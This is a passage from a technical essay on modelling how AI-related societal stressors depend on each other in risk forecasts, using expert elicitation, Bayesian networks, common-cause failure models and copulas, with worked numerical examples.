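| Answers drawn separately for each step | 12.5% | 3.2% |

With separate draws, seven of the eight possible chains contain at least one 10%. Only one of the two people gave such an answer.

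The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. The essay uses the geometric mean of odds, as its author confirmed in a reply to a commenter. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of probabilities, and converts the result back to a probability. It is a reasonable way to pool opinions, but the essay also treats the results as possible worlds, some with high risk and some with low. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of the risks. If half of the possible worlds have a 0.1% risk and half have 72.9%, the chance is 36.5%.

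The author reports that the result passed several sensitivity and validation checks. People who expected artificial general intelligence after 2070 didn't answer very differently from those who expected it sooner, and respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their own steps. The second check supports the survey, but it's also a good reason to keep each person's answers together. The author says the conclusion is mathematically inevitable if catastrophe requires every toss in a series of weighted coin tosses to come up heads. That holds if each coin's weight is drawn separately, but much less so if the coins are all weighted the same way.

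The 1.6% is therefore probably too low as a summary of what the 42 people believed. The essay's advice to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world still holds, and the criticism may even strengthen it, because keeping each person's answers together spreads the results more widely.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

A simulation can avoid this problem by choosing one expert at random in each run and using all of that expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives a labour shock and institutional failure a probability of 10% each, another gives them 30% and 50%, and both think the two events are independent. The average marginals are 20% and 30%. The joint probability is 1% for the first expert and 15% for the second, so the average is 8%. Choosing an expert separately for each marginal would give 6%.

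The 8% is right for a forecaster who doesn't know which expert to trust. A labour shock would be evidence for the more pessimistic expert's view, so it should raise her estimate of institutional failure from 30% to 40%, even though neither expert believes the two are linked. She shouldn't then multiply the 8% by 1.2 for a causal link unless the experts believe in one.

Keeping answers together doesn't help if the experts all rely on the same evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Discussion can make shared evidence harder to detect. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi process, and experts who have read one another's reasoning may agree partly because they all saw one person's evidence. The forecaster should keep the answers from before the discussion and ask each expert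 which sources they used. If six of the ten rely on the same report, she could give those six the combined weight of one or two experts.

Reducing bias is a main objective of Werner and Hanea's guidance on eliciting dependence. A facilitator can correct some biases by asking better questions, but rewording a question doesn't give the experts evidence they lack.

### Language models as estimators

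Few people are experts on both AI and, say, the rule of law. Murray and colleagues therefore also try using language models to estimate the probabilities, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. Other researchers have begun to automate more of the work with pipelines that read papers, write forecasting questions, split them into parts and reconcile the results of several methods. When a question is split, a model can make the same errors as a person. It may give the parts probabilities that are too high, or give each step in a chain a probability that is too low.

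A model that does well on single questions may still give inconsistent answers to related ones. Suppose it estimates a 36% chance of institutional failure given a labour shock, and a 30% chance of a labour shock given institutional failure. If the marginal probabilities are 20% for a labour shock and 30% for institutional failure, the first answer makes the joint probability 7.2% and the second makes it 9%, so at least one of the four figures must be wrong.

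The forecaster should ask for each figure in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, a model can calculate the last answer from the others, which tests its arithmetic and not whether its judgements are stable. She should also change the wording and the order, and check how much the answers change. Answers that agree perfectly can still be inaccurate, since a model that wrongly treats every pair of stressors as independent is completely coherent.

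Averaging a hundred answers from one model reduces random variation but leaves any error the model makes every time, so it isn't equivalent to asking a hundred experts. Different models may share errors too, because they learn from much of the same text.

### A script for one pair

The questions below use the earlier definitions of a labour shock and institutional failure, and the numbers in brackets are illustrative answers. The expert should read the definitions before the questions, and should know that "both" means that both events happen within the ten years, in either order.

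1. Which data, reports or people have most influenced your view of these two risks?
2. Imagine 1,000 versions of the next ten years, all consistent with what you know today. How many include a labour shock? (200)
3. How many include institutional failure, whether or not there is a labour shock? (300)
4. Of the 200 with a labour shock, how many also include institutional failure? (72)
5. Of the 800 without a labour shock, how many include institutional failure? (228)
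6. What explains the difference between your last two answers, and what might make it smaller or reverse it?
7. Here are your answers as a table, with 72 futures that have both, 128 with only a labour shock, 228 with only institutional failure and 572 with neither. Which number looks wrong to you?

The answers to questions 4 and 5 should add up to the answer to question 3. An expert who answers 300 to question 3 but 72 and 240 to questions 4 and 5, which add up to 312, may have forgotten that the 300 should already allow for labour shocks. The forecaster should ask the expert which of the three answers to change, rather than scale the numbers down herself.

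## Modelling common causes and knock-on effects with Bayesian networks

The elicitation script shows how often an expert expects a labour shock and institutional failure to occur together, but it leaves out the other five pairs of stressors. Even all six joint probabilities wouldn't determine how often three or four stressors coincide. A Bayesian network fills these gaps with assumptions about causes. It is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method in the 1980s.

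### Nodes, arrows and tables

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts of a Bayesian network. Each variable is a node with a list of possible states, such as "labour shock" and "no labour shock". An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the parent's state affects the child's probabilities. A node without parents has a marginal probability for each state. Every other node has a probability table with one row for each combination of its parents' states.

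To find the probability of a complete future, we take the matching entry from each table and multiply them:

P(all the variables) = product of P(each variable given its parents)

If two stressors share a parent, leaving out an arrow between them also assumes that they are independent once we know the parent's state.

These assumptions greatly reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so a full joint distribution needs 31 separate probabilities (the last follows because they all sum to 100%). The network in the next example needs nine.

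### Fast AI progress as a common driver

Suppose there is a 40% chance of fast AI progress during the decade, and that fast progress makes all four stressors more likely. These illustrative figures replace the earlier equal split between fast and slow futures.

| | Fast progress (40%) | Slower progress (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour shock | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Conflict | 16% | 6% | 10% |
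| Energy shortage | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| Institutional failure | 42% | 22% | 30% |

The marginals are the same as before. For a labour shock, 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. The only arrows run from AI progress to each stressor, so the stressors are independent within each column, and the calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the chance of no stressor in each column. With fast progress it is 0.65 × 0.84 × 0.60 × 0.58, or 19.0%. With slower progress it is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.85 × 0.78, or 56.1%.
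2. Weight the two results by the chance of each kind of progress: 0.4 × 19.0% + 0.6 × 56.1% = 41.3%.
3. Subtract from 100%. The chance of at least one stressor is 58.7%.

If progress is fast, the chance of all four is 0.35 × 0.16 × 0.40 × 0.42, or 0.94%. The chance falls to 0.02% if progress is slower, and the weighted average is 0.39%.

| | Fast progress | Slower progress | Overall | If independent |
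|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one stressor | 81.0% | 43.9% | 58.7% | 62.2% |
| Two or more | 40.7% | 8.4% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Three or more | 10.3% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| All four | 0.94% | 0.02% | 0.39% | 0.15% |

The average is still 0.85 stressors per decade, but futures with fast progress now average 1.33, compared with 0.53 in the others.

A short formula gives the strength of the link between any two of these stressors. For each stressor, take the gap between its two conditional probabilities. Then:

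P(both) − P(both if independent) = 0.4 × 0.6 × first gap × second gap

For a labour shock and institutional failure, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 25% × 20%, or 1.2 percentage points, which raises the joint probability from 6% to the 7.2% found earlier. A driver that affects only one stressor creates no link between the two, because one of the gaps is zero. If fast progress is almost certain, 0.4 × 0.6 becomes something like 0.99 × 0.01, and the link nearly disappears.

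Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from events. Observing a labour shock would raise the probability of fast progress from 40% to 70%, because futures with fast progress account for 14 of the 20 percentage points in the probability of a labour shock. The probability of institutional failure would then be 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 22%, or 36%, although labour shocks and institutional failure don't affect each other. If a conflict followed, the probability of fast progress would rise to 86%, and an energy shortage as well would raise it to 94%.

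This version links every pair positively, which may be wrong for labour shocks and energy shortages, since a lack of power can slow automation. The forecaster can add an arrow from energy shortage to labour shock. Suppose that, with fast progress, the probability of a labour shock is 20% if there is an energy shortage and 45% if there isn't. The overall probability of a labour shock with fast progress is still 35%, but the chance of both stressors occurring falls from 6.5% to 4.1%, which is below the 5% expected under independence. The calculations below leave this arrow out.

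### What an arrow claims

The 7.2% is consistent with both a network in which fast AI progress causes both stressors and one with an arrow from labour shock to institutional failure. No amount of data on the two stressors alone would be enough to distinguish these networks.

The two networks predict different policy effects, though. Suppose a government prevents every labour shock by paying firms to keep their workers. The chance of institutional failure falls from 30% to 28.5%, its probability without a labour shock, if labour shocks damage institutions, but stays at 30% if AI progress is the only link. Without the policy, observing a decade with no labour shock would lower the estimate to 28.5% in both networks. In the common-driver network, this is because the absence of a shock would be evidence of slower AI progress.

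*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that the graph itself is a strong assumption and can be hard to validate fully. A forecaster who only wants the total risk can tolerate a wrong arrow if the joint probabilities are right, but one who is advising a government needs the arrows to be right too. When nobody can identify the causes, Murray and colleagues suggest copulas, which describe how risks vary together without modelling why.

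### From stressors to serious harm

To estimate the probability of serious harm, we add a node for it with arrows from all four stressors. Its table needs 16 rows, one for each combination of stressors, and few experts could fill them in reliably. A noisy-OR gate calculates all 16 from five numbers, which are the probability that each stressor would cause serious harm if it occurred and a "leak" probability for causes that the network doesn't model. The gate assumes that each of these causes acts independently.

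P(serious harm) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product of (1 − chance of causing harm) for each stressor that occurs

Suppose the leak is 1%, and the chance of causing serious harm is 5% for a labour shock, 20% for a conflict, 3% for an energy shortage and 8% for institutional failure. These illustrative figures are an alternative to the earlier ones, which depended only on the number of stressors. If only a labour shock and institutional failure occur, the chance of serious harm is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 13.5%. If all four stressors occur, it is 32.9%.

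When the stressors are independent, we first multiply each one's probability by its chance of causing serious harm. A labour shock causes serious harm in 20% × 5%, or 1%, of futures, and the other three stressors cause it in 2%, 0.75% and 2.4%. We then multiply the chances of avoiding harm from each source, including the leak. This gives 0.99 (for the leak) × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9925 × 0.976, or 93.04%, so the overall risk is 6.96%.

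With the common driver, the same calculation gives 10.10% for fast progress and 4.82% for slower progress. The weighted average is 6.93%, so the driver hardly changes the risk, even though it more than doubles the chance of all four stressors.

This happens because the stressors act separately. The leak and the four contributions add up to 7.15%, and the risk can't be higher than that, however the stressors depend on each other. The risk is slightly lower than the sum because in some futures two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Dependence changes only this overlap, which is 0.19 percentage points under independence and 0.22 with the common driver.

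Dependence matters much more if serious harm requires several stressors at once.

| When serious harm occurs | If independent | With the common driver | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stressor can cause it separately (noisy-OR) | 6.96% | 6.93% | −0.4% |
| It becomes more likely as stressors accumulate (the earlier 1%, 4%, 15% and 40%) | 5.8% | 6.2% | +8% |
| Whenever three or more stressors occur | 2.9% | 4.5% | +57% |
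| Only when all four occur | 0.15% | 0.39% | +159% |

A noisy-OR gate can also allow for causes that do extra harm in combination. Suppose experts put the chance of serious harm at 25% when only a labour shock and institutional failure occur, not the 13.5% calculated above. The forecaster can add a cause that operates whenever both occur and has a 13.3% chance of producing harm. The total probability of serious harm is then 7.6% if the stressors are independent and 7.7% with the common driver, so dependence now raises the risk slightly.

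Other inputs can affect the total far more. Leaving out the 1% leak lowers it from 6.93% to 5.99%, a change more than thirty times as large as the driver's effect. Raising conflict's chance of causing harm from 20% to 30% increases it to 7.9%.

The outcome node also shows how studying only disasters can mislead. Even if the stressors are independent, a labour shock occurs in 35% of the futures with serious harm but no conflict, and in only 23% of those with both serious harm and a conflict, because a conflict makes a labour shock less necessary to explain the harm. A researcher who studied only disasters would find a negative link between labour shocks and conflicts that doesn't exist across all futures.

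### Direct and total effects

A network with knock-on effects makes it easy to count a causal route twice. In a separate invented example, conflict directly causes serious harm 16% of the time. It also causes institutional failure 60% of the time, and institutional failure has an 8% chance of causing serious harm. We ignore all other causes.

A conflict has a 16% chance of causing serious harm directly and a 60% × 8%, or 4.8%, chance of causing it through institutions. The total chance of serious harm after a conflict is therefore 1 − 0.84 × 0.952, or 20.0%.

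If the forecaster enters 20% on the arrow from conflict to serious harm and keeps the route through institutions, she gets 1 − 0.80 × 0.952, or 23.8%. The extra 3.8 percentage points come from counting the institutional route twice.

This mistake is easy to make because historical records usually show total effects. A count of wars that led to mass death will include some in which most people died because the government collapsed. To get the direct effect, the forecaster has to estimate how often a war would cause serious harm if institutions kept working. She could instead enter the 20% and drop the route through institutions, but the network would no longer show that protecting institutions during a war would cut the risk from 20% to 16%.

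Murray and colleagues have a similar rule for modelling cyberattacks. They avoid adding a step that could fail only for reasons that an earlier step already covers.

If the forecaster added the 60% to the running example, they would have to set the probability of institutional failure without a conflict at 26.7% to keep the marginal probability of institutional failure at 30%.

### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

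Nuclear engineers have modelled common causes for decades, because a plant's backup systems are much less useful if they fail together. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators, any one of which can power its safety systems, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the alpha factor model in its own risk models of plants. Its inputs are the shares of past failure events in which exactly one, two or three components failed, which we can write as a1, a2 and a3. If Q is the chance that a given component fails, the chance that all three fail is:

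(a1 × Q)³ + 1.5 × (a1 × Q) × (a2 × Q) + a3 × Q

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers one separate failure alongside a shared failure of the other two, and the third covers a single cause that disables all three. Suppose that of 100 past failure events, 95 involved one generator, four involved two and one involved all three. The formula then gives a probability of about 107 in a million that all three fail.

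The simpler beta factor model assumes that any shared cause disables every component. In the same data, 5% of a given generator's failures share a cause with the failure of at least one other generator.

| Method | Chance that all three generators fail |
|---|---|
| Independence | 1 in a million |
| Alpha factor model | about 107 in a million |
| Beta factor model | about 501 in a million |

The beta factor model overestimates the risk here because most of the shared causes disabled only two generators. Its estimate is about five times too high, whereas assuming independence gives an estimate more than a hundred times too low. The NRC handbook suggests that the beta factor model can be useful when there is little information about common causes.

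These ratios don't apply directly to the four stressors. Most common-cause models treat the components as identical and rely on records of many failures. Labour shocks and wars are very different from each other, and we have few records of either.

The idea of a single shock that disables everything is still useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster, such as an invasion, that causes all four stressors, and that they are otherwise independent, with each stressor's overall probability the same as before. The chance of all four is then 1.1%, nearly three times the 0.39% with fast AI progress as the driver. But the chance of at least one is 61.0%, which is much closer to the 62.2% under independence than the figure with fast AI progress is. A forecaster who considers only drivers that make each stressor somewhat more likely could miss most of the risk of all four occurring together.

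*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer approach that explicitly includes the causes of failures. This seems sensible, since a ratio that combines all causes can't show how much removing one of them would help.

### SaferAI's method for cyberattacks

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the most detailed attempts to use Bayesian networks for AI risk. In it, Murray and colleagues connect the steps of an attack with three kinds of gate. An AND gate requires every step to succeed. With an OR gate, the attacker can try every step and needs only one to succeed. With a CHOICE gate, the attacker can try only one step, and it must succeed. If two ways into a computer network each work 30% of the time, the attacker's chance of getting in is 51% with an OR gate, assuming the two are independent, and 30% with a CHOICE gate.

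The method avoids one common form of double counting. Suppose both attack paths begin with a stolen password, which the attacker obtains 50% of the time, and each path then works 60% of the time. Each path has a 30% chance of success overall. Treating them as independent gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, which is too high because the attacker needs to obtain the password only once. The correct figure is 50% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly.

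When several steps depend on the same thing, such as the attacker's skill, the method gives them a shared parent node. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark as a parent of many of the steps. A system with a high score makes all those steps easier, so their probabilities rise together.

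A shared parent creates dependence only if its state is uncertain. The companion report sets the score at one of two levels, the best current performance or near-perfect performance. The score is fixed within each scenario, so any remaining dependence must come from something else, such as skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

The companion report also takes a shortcut when it multiplies conditional probabilities. Experts estimate each step given success at the previous step, not at all the earlier ones. This is harmless if an attacker can't complete a step without having completed all the steps before it. It doesn't work for stressors, which can occur in any combination. With the common driver, the correct calculation for all four is:

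20% × 13% × 36.5% × 40.9% = 0.39%

Each figure after the first is conditional on all the stressors before it. If each were conditional only on the previous one, the result would be:

20% × 13% × 31% × 34.8% = 0.28%

This is more than a quarter too low because each additional stressor is further evidence of fast AI progress, and the shortcut leaves out most of that evidence.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. They assume that alternative paths are independent unless the network gives them something in common. They also leave out the leak, though they accept that it is important and that they may have missed some paths to success. In the running example, leaving out the leak would matter far more than the dependence between the stressors.

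They also don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, though they expect more people to attempt attacks that are more likely to work. Suppose half of possible futures have 10 attackers who each succeed 10% of the time, and half have 30 who each succeed 30% of the time. The average number of successful attacks is five, but multiplying the averages (20 attackers and a 20% success rate) gives only four.

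The companion report covers nine types of attack, and in seven of them, the AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for diffuse risks such as labour disruption. The gates suit an attack because it has a goal and a fairly clear list of steps. A labour shock has neither. A forecaster can still use the shared parents and the rule about shared steps, but she would have to justify the structure of her network in some other way.

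### Turning evidence into tables

In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI creates an unacceptable cyber risk. They criticise AI companies for relying on vague thresholds such as "meaningful" help to attackers, and want to replace these with probabilities that people can update. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information. In their diagram, variables such as an AI system's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message.

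The diagram is only an illustration, and the evidence Jackson and colleagues collect shows why the tables are hard to fill in. In one study, people clicked on the links in 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, the same rate as for messages from human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter detected 97.25% of phishing messages. Multiplying 54% by the 2.75% that get through gives a success rate of about 1.5%. But this assumes that messages that fool the filter are no more convincing to people than the rest, which may well be false. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting such test results into probabilities.

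They suggest combining expert judgement with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of cases. For example, if an expert puts the probability of institutional failure given a labour shock at 36%, a forecaster could treat that as equivalent to 25 labour shocks, nine of them with institutional failure. If she then found records of five real labour shocks, three with institutional failure, her new estimate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%. The choice of 25 matters a lot, because if she had treated the expert's estimate as 100 cases, it would have risen only to about 37%.

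Jackson and colleagues argue that these networks suit rare catastrophes because they don't need a history of similar events. They cite research that uses Bayesian networks to model how an accident in one unit of a chemical plant spreads to others. Needing less data is an advantage, but when there is none, the probability tables contain only expert opinion, and the network can make weak estimates look more solid than they are.

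### Growing tables and feedback loops

In September 2026 another paper, based on a workshop of 22 experts, described independence as the usual assumption in AI risk models and called it "rarely justified". Jackson and colleagues give the example of AI capabilities, which tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

Modelling every link requires many more estimates, however, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The paper warns that the extra parameters needed to describe these links may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them. Modelling a common driver instead takes only 21 numbers for ten stressors, one for the driver and two for each stressor, but it leaves out any link that doesn't run through the driver.

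The conditional tables grow even faster than the number of pairs. The table for a node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows. A noisy-OR gate would need only 11 numbers for ten parents, but it can't represent stressors that do extra harm together unless the forecaster adds those combinations. Workshop participants doubted that the data now available justify much extra complexity, and expected the field to need several models rather than one.

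Feedback loops are a more basic problem, because the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a circle. If job losses weaken institutions and weak institutions cause further job losses, the forecaster can't draw arrows in both directions between the two nodes. She can instead split the decade in half and give each stressor a node for each half. Arrows can then run from an early labour shock to a late institutional failure, and from an early institutional failure to a late labour shock.

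This makes the network much larger. If each late stressor depends on AI progress and all four early stressors, its table has 32 rows, and the whole network needs 137 numbers instead of nine. With ten one-year periods and different tables for each year, it would need 1,161. Using the same tables every year brings the total back to 137, but it assumes that the links never change, which is hard to believe in a decade of fast AI progress.

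Jackson and colleagues mention two alternatives: keeping the network simple and updating it often, or simulating many individual people, firms or governments. A simulation can include feedback naturally, but it needs rules for how each of them reacts, and there is little data on how governments would respond to mass automation. For the running example, two half-decades are probably enough, with arrows only for the loops that experts consider most important. If the only loop is between labour shocks and institutional failure, the late node for each needs just three parents: AI progress and the early states of both stressors.

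## Modelling dependence with copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one and describes all the dependence between them. Unlike a Bayesian network, it doesn't need a list of causes, which nobody can supply for some stressors. It can also model stressors that come in degrees, such as job losses and failing courts, whereas the networks in the previous section treat each stressor as something that either happens or doesn't. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for modelling how risks move together without assuming that one causes another, but they warn that the right copula can be hard to choose. Two reasonable copulas can give answers that differ by a factor of twenty.

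### Sklar's theorem

Suppose we measure the worst labour stress and the worst institutional stress of the decade on two indices, where higher numbers are worse. Let F(x) be the probability that the labour index is at most x, G(y) the probability that the institutional index is at most y, and H(x, y) the probability that both are true. Sklar's theorem, which dates from 1959, states that there is always a copula C for which

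H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

We can split any joint distribution into the separate distributions of its variables and a copula that links them. Conversely, any copula and any two separate distributions make a valid joint distribution. One team can therefore estimate job losses, another institutional decline, and a third the link between them, without redoing each other's work.

The inputs to the copula are percentiles, usually written u and v. An index at its 90th percentile has u = 0.9. If the indices are independent, C(u, v) is u × v. If they are always at the same percentile, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, which is the upper Fréchet bound. Because the copula uses only percentiles, it stays the same whether we measure job losses in thousands, as percentages or on a logarithmic scale.

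### Rank correlation and tail dependence

An ordinary correlation coefficient changes when we stretch a scale unevenly, so people who work with copulas prefer rank correlations. The most common is Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of possible decades drawn at random. A pair is concordant if the decade with the worse labour index also has the worse institutional index, and discordant if that decade has the better institutional index.

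tau = P(concordant) − P(discordant)

A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of such pairs are concordant and 25% discordant. Spearman's rho, the main alternative, is the ordinary correlation between the two percentiles.

Tau averages over good and bad decades alike, so it can't show whether the link holds in the worst ones. Tail dependence measures that. If U and V are the percentiles of the two indices, the coefficient of upper tail dependence is

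λ = the limit of P(V > u given U > u) as u approaches 1

If λ is 0.4, even the rarest labour disasters have about a 40% chance of coinciding with an equally rare institutional one. If λ is zero, the link fades as the events become more extreme, however strong it is in ordinary decades. Lower tail dependence measures the same thing for unusually calm outcomes.

### Four families

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the joint normal distribution and has one correlation, ρ, for each pair. Gudendorf and Segers (2009) explain in *Extreme-Value Copulas* that its extremes become independent in the limit for any correlation below 1. The Student t copula comes from a distribution with heavier tails and has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom. Lower values of this parameter give stronger tail dependence. Both copulas have the same dependence at the good and bad extremes.

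The Clayton and Gumbel copulas don't. Each has a single parameter, θ.

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

The Clayton copula makes the indices most strongly dependent at low values, and the Gumbel copula does so at high values. If the indices measure stress, Clayton describes a world in which calm labour markets and calm politics go together but disasters in the two mostly occur separately. Gumbel describes a world in which ordinary job losses have little to do with the courts but a collapse in employment tends to come with a collapse in institutions.

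### Clayton and Gumbel worked by hand

Suppose an expert gives the two indices a tau of 0.5. For the Clayton copula, *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) uses θ = 2τ/(1 − τ), which gives 2. For the Gumbel copula, θ = 1/(1 − τ), which is also 2.

Call the value that an index has a 10% chance of exceeding its 1-in-10 level. The chance that both indices exceed it comes from inclusion-exclusion:

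P(both above) = 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9)

1. For Clayton, 0.9^−2 is 1.2346. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 1.4691, and one over the square root of that is 0.8250. The answer is 0.8250 − 0.8, or 2.5%.
2. For Gumbel with θ = 2 and equal inputs, the formula shrinks to u^√2. Since 0.9^1.4142 is 0.8616, the answer is 6.2%.

Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 gives the chance that both pass their 1-in-100 levels, which is 0.029% for Clayton and 0.589% for Gumbel. In the table below, the Gaussian and t copulas also have a tau of 0.5 (ρ = 0.71), and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

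| Copula | Both above 1-in-10 | Both above 1-in-100 | Upper tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Clayton | 2.5% | 0.029% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 4.7% | 0.27% | 0 |
| Student t | 5.2% | 0.43% | 0.40 |
| Gumbel | 6.2% | 0.589% | 0.59 |

If an expert supplies only the rank correlation, the estimated chance that both indices pass their 1-in-100 levels can therefore differ twentyfold depending on the copula. The choice of copula matters much less for the chance that at least one index passes its 1-in-100 level, which is 1.97% with Clayton and 1.41% with Gumbel.

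Double disasters are usually too rare to show which copula is right. Even if the Gumbel copula were correct, 100 independent records would have a 55% chance of containing no case in which both indices passed their 1-in-100 levels. In practice, analysts choose the family that best fits all the data, most of which comes from ordinary periods, and extrapolate to the extremes.

It is also easy to apply the right family in the wrong direction. A rule-of-law score and an employment rate are both worse when they are lower. With such measures, the same Clayton copula puts the chance of a double 1-in-100 disaster at 0.71%, 24 times the figure for stress indices. *Copula-Based Bivariate Kumaraswamy–Teissier Distributions* (Mishra, Kayal and Azad, 2026) shows how to rotate a copula to suit the data. Rotating Clayton by 180 degrees moves its tail dependence to the high end, and rotating it by 90 or 270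 degrees produces negative dependence. The forecaster would need a 90- or 270-degree rotation if power shortages held back automation.

### Why yes-or-no events need less

Copulas are mostly unnecessary for two events that each either happen or don't, because the marginal probabilities and one more number determine the probability of every combination. If the marginals are 20% for a labour shock and 30% for institutional failure, the third number can be the joint probability of 7.2% or the 36% probability of institutional failure given a labour shock. Each can be calculated from the other.

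The table also leaves the copula almost entirely undetermined. Genest and Neslehova show that two yes-or-no variables determine the copula at only a single point. Here, neither event happens in 57.2% of futures, so the only requirement is that C(0.8, 0.7) = 0.572. By their formula, tau can be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.88 for copulas that meet this requirement.

Rank correlations computed from the events themselves are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the events' marginal probabilities. If two events each have a probability of 20% and always happen together, their Kendall's tau is only 0.32, because 68% of pairs of decades are ties.

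Genest and Neslehova still consider copula models valid for such data and useful for simulations and for testing assumptions. With four yes-or-no stressors, for example, a Gaussian copula fitted to the six pairs would also supply the probabilities of three or all four occurring together, but those extra figures would come from the assumed shape of the copula rather than from anything the experts had said.

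### Graded stressors and moving thresholds

Copulas are worth using when the severity of a stressor matters and readers want probabilities for several thresholds. The example counts a 5-point fall in employment as a labour shock, but a finance ministry might care about a 3-point fall and a disaster agency about a 10-point fall. With a copula, the forecaster can estimate probabilities for both without a new round of elicitation.

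The analyst risks extrapolating from a link measured at moderate thresholds. Suppose she fits three copulas to the illustrative joint probability of 7.2%, then uses them to estimate the chance that much worse versions of the same two stressors both occur. These have probabilities of 2% and 3%, so if they were independent, the chance of both would be 0.06%.

| Copula fitted to the 7.2% | Kendall's tau | Chance of both severe events | Likelihood multiplication factor |
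|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 0.13 | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.11% | 1.8 |
| Gumbel | 0.06 | 0.24% | 4.0 |

All three copulas give the same factor, 1.2, for the original events. For the severe events they differ threefold, and the copula with the weakest rank correlation gives the highest risk.

It would also help a great deal to ask the expert how likely institutions would be to collapse on the 3% scale during the decade if employment collapsed on the 2% scale. An answer of about 4% fits the Clayton copula, 5% fits the Gaussian and 12% fits the Gumbel. People find small probabilities hard to judge, so the answer will be rough, but a rough answer about the extremes is more useful here than a precise tau.

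### Credit pricing before 2008

The Gaussian copula became notorious through its use on pools of loans and bonds. Banks sold claims on these pools, called collateralized debt obligations. The safest claims lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together, so their value was highly sensitive to the dependence between defaults.

*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the history of the Gaussian copula model from documents and 114 interviews. Oldrich Vasicek developed the first version used in finance but did not mention copulas. People recognised the earlier models as Gaussian copulas only after David X. Li borrowed the idea of a copula function from actuarial science. Rating agencies and the derivatives departments of investment banks adopted models from this family.

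In a simple version, each borrower has a hidden score that combines the state of the economy with the borrower's own luck, and defaults if the score falls too low. Both parts follow bell curves. The share of the score that comes from the economy determines the correlation between borrowers' scores.

Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default. Under the model, the chance that more than a fifth of them default is 0.37% if the correlation is 0.1, but 4.3%, more than eleven times as high, if it is 0.3. An investor who would lose money only if more than a fifth defaulted could badly misjudge the risk by getting the correlation alone wrong.

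In the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for helping to bring down the world financial system. The usual defence is that the users were at fault, and Salmon's account partly supports this. He wrote that banks dismissed warnings about the formula's limitations, partly because the managers in charge didn't understand the arguments and partly because they were making too much money.

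MacKenzie and Spears also think Salmon's argument needs qualifying. Their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), shows that the banks' modellers did not accept the outputs uncritically, and that some were highly critical of Gaussian copulas. But banks also used the model for communication, risk control and especially setting bonuses. MacKenzie and Spears had interviewed 29 people before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, which matters because anyone interviewed later had a reason to avoid blame.

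The defence is right about the inputs, since a correlation estimated in calm years would have misled users of any copula. It is less convincing about the formula, because a Gaussian copula has no tail dependence at any correlation below 1. With ρ at 0.71, the chance that the second index passes its threshold once the first has done so falls from 47% at the 1-in-10 level to 27% at the 1-in-100 level and 10% at the 1-in-10,000 level. With a Gumbel copula, it stays close to 59% at the rarest levels. Someone who knew this and still used the Gaussian copula to price protection against mass default was misusing it, but the weakness was in the formula.

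### More than two variables

A copula for several stressors has to describe the dependence between every pair. The Gaussian copula can give each pair its own correlation, but it has no tail dependence for any pair, and the correlations have to be compatible with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C can't be uncorrelated.

The standard Gumbel copula for many variables has the opposite limitation, with one parameter for every pair. This makes it easy to calculate with. Béranger and Padoan (2026), in *Modeling extremal dependence in multivariate and spatial problems*, give an approximation for the chance that at least one of several quantities passes a high threshold. For a Gumbel copula it becomes

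P(at least one) ≈ (p1^θ + p2^θ + … )^(1/θ)

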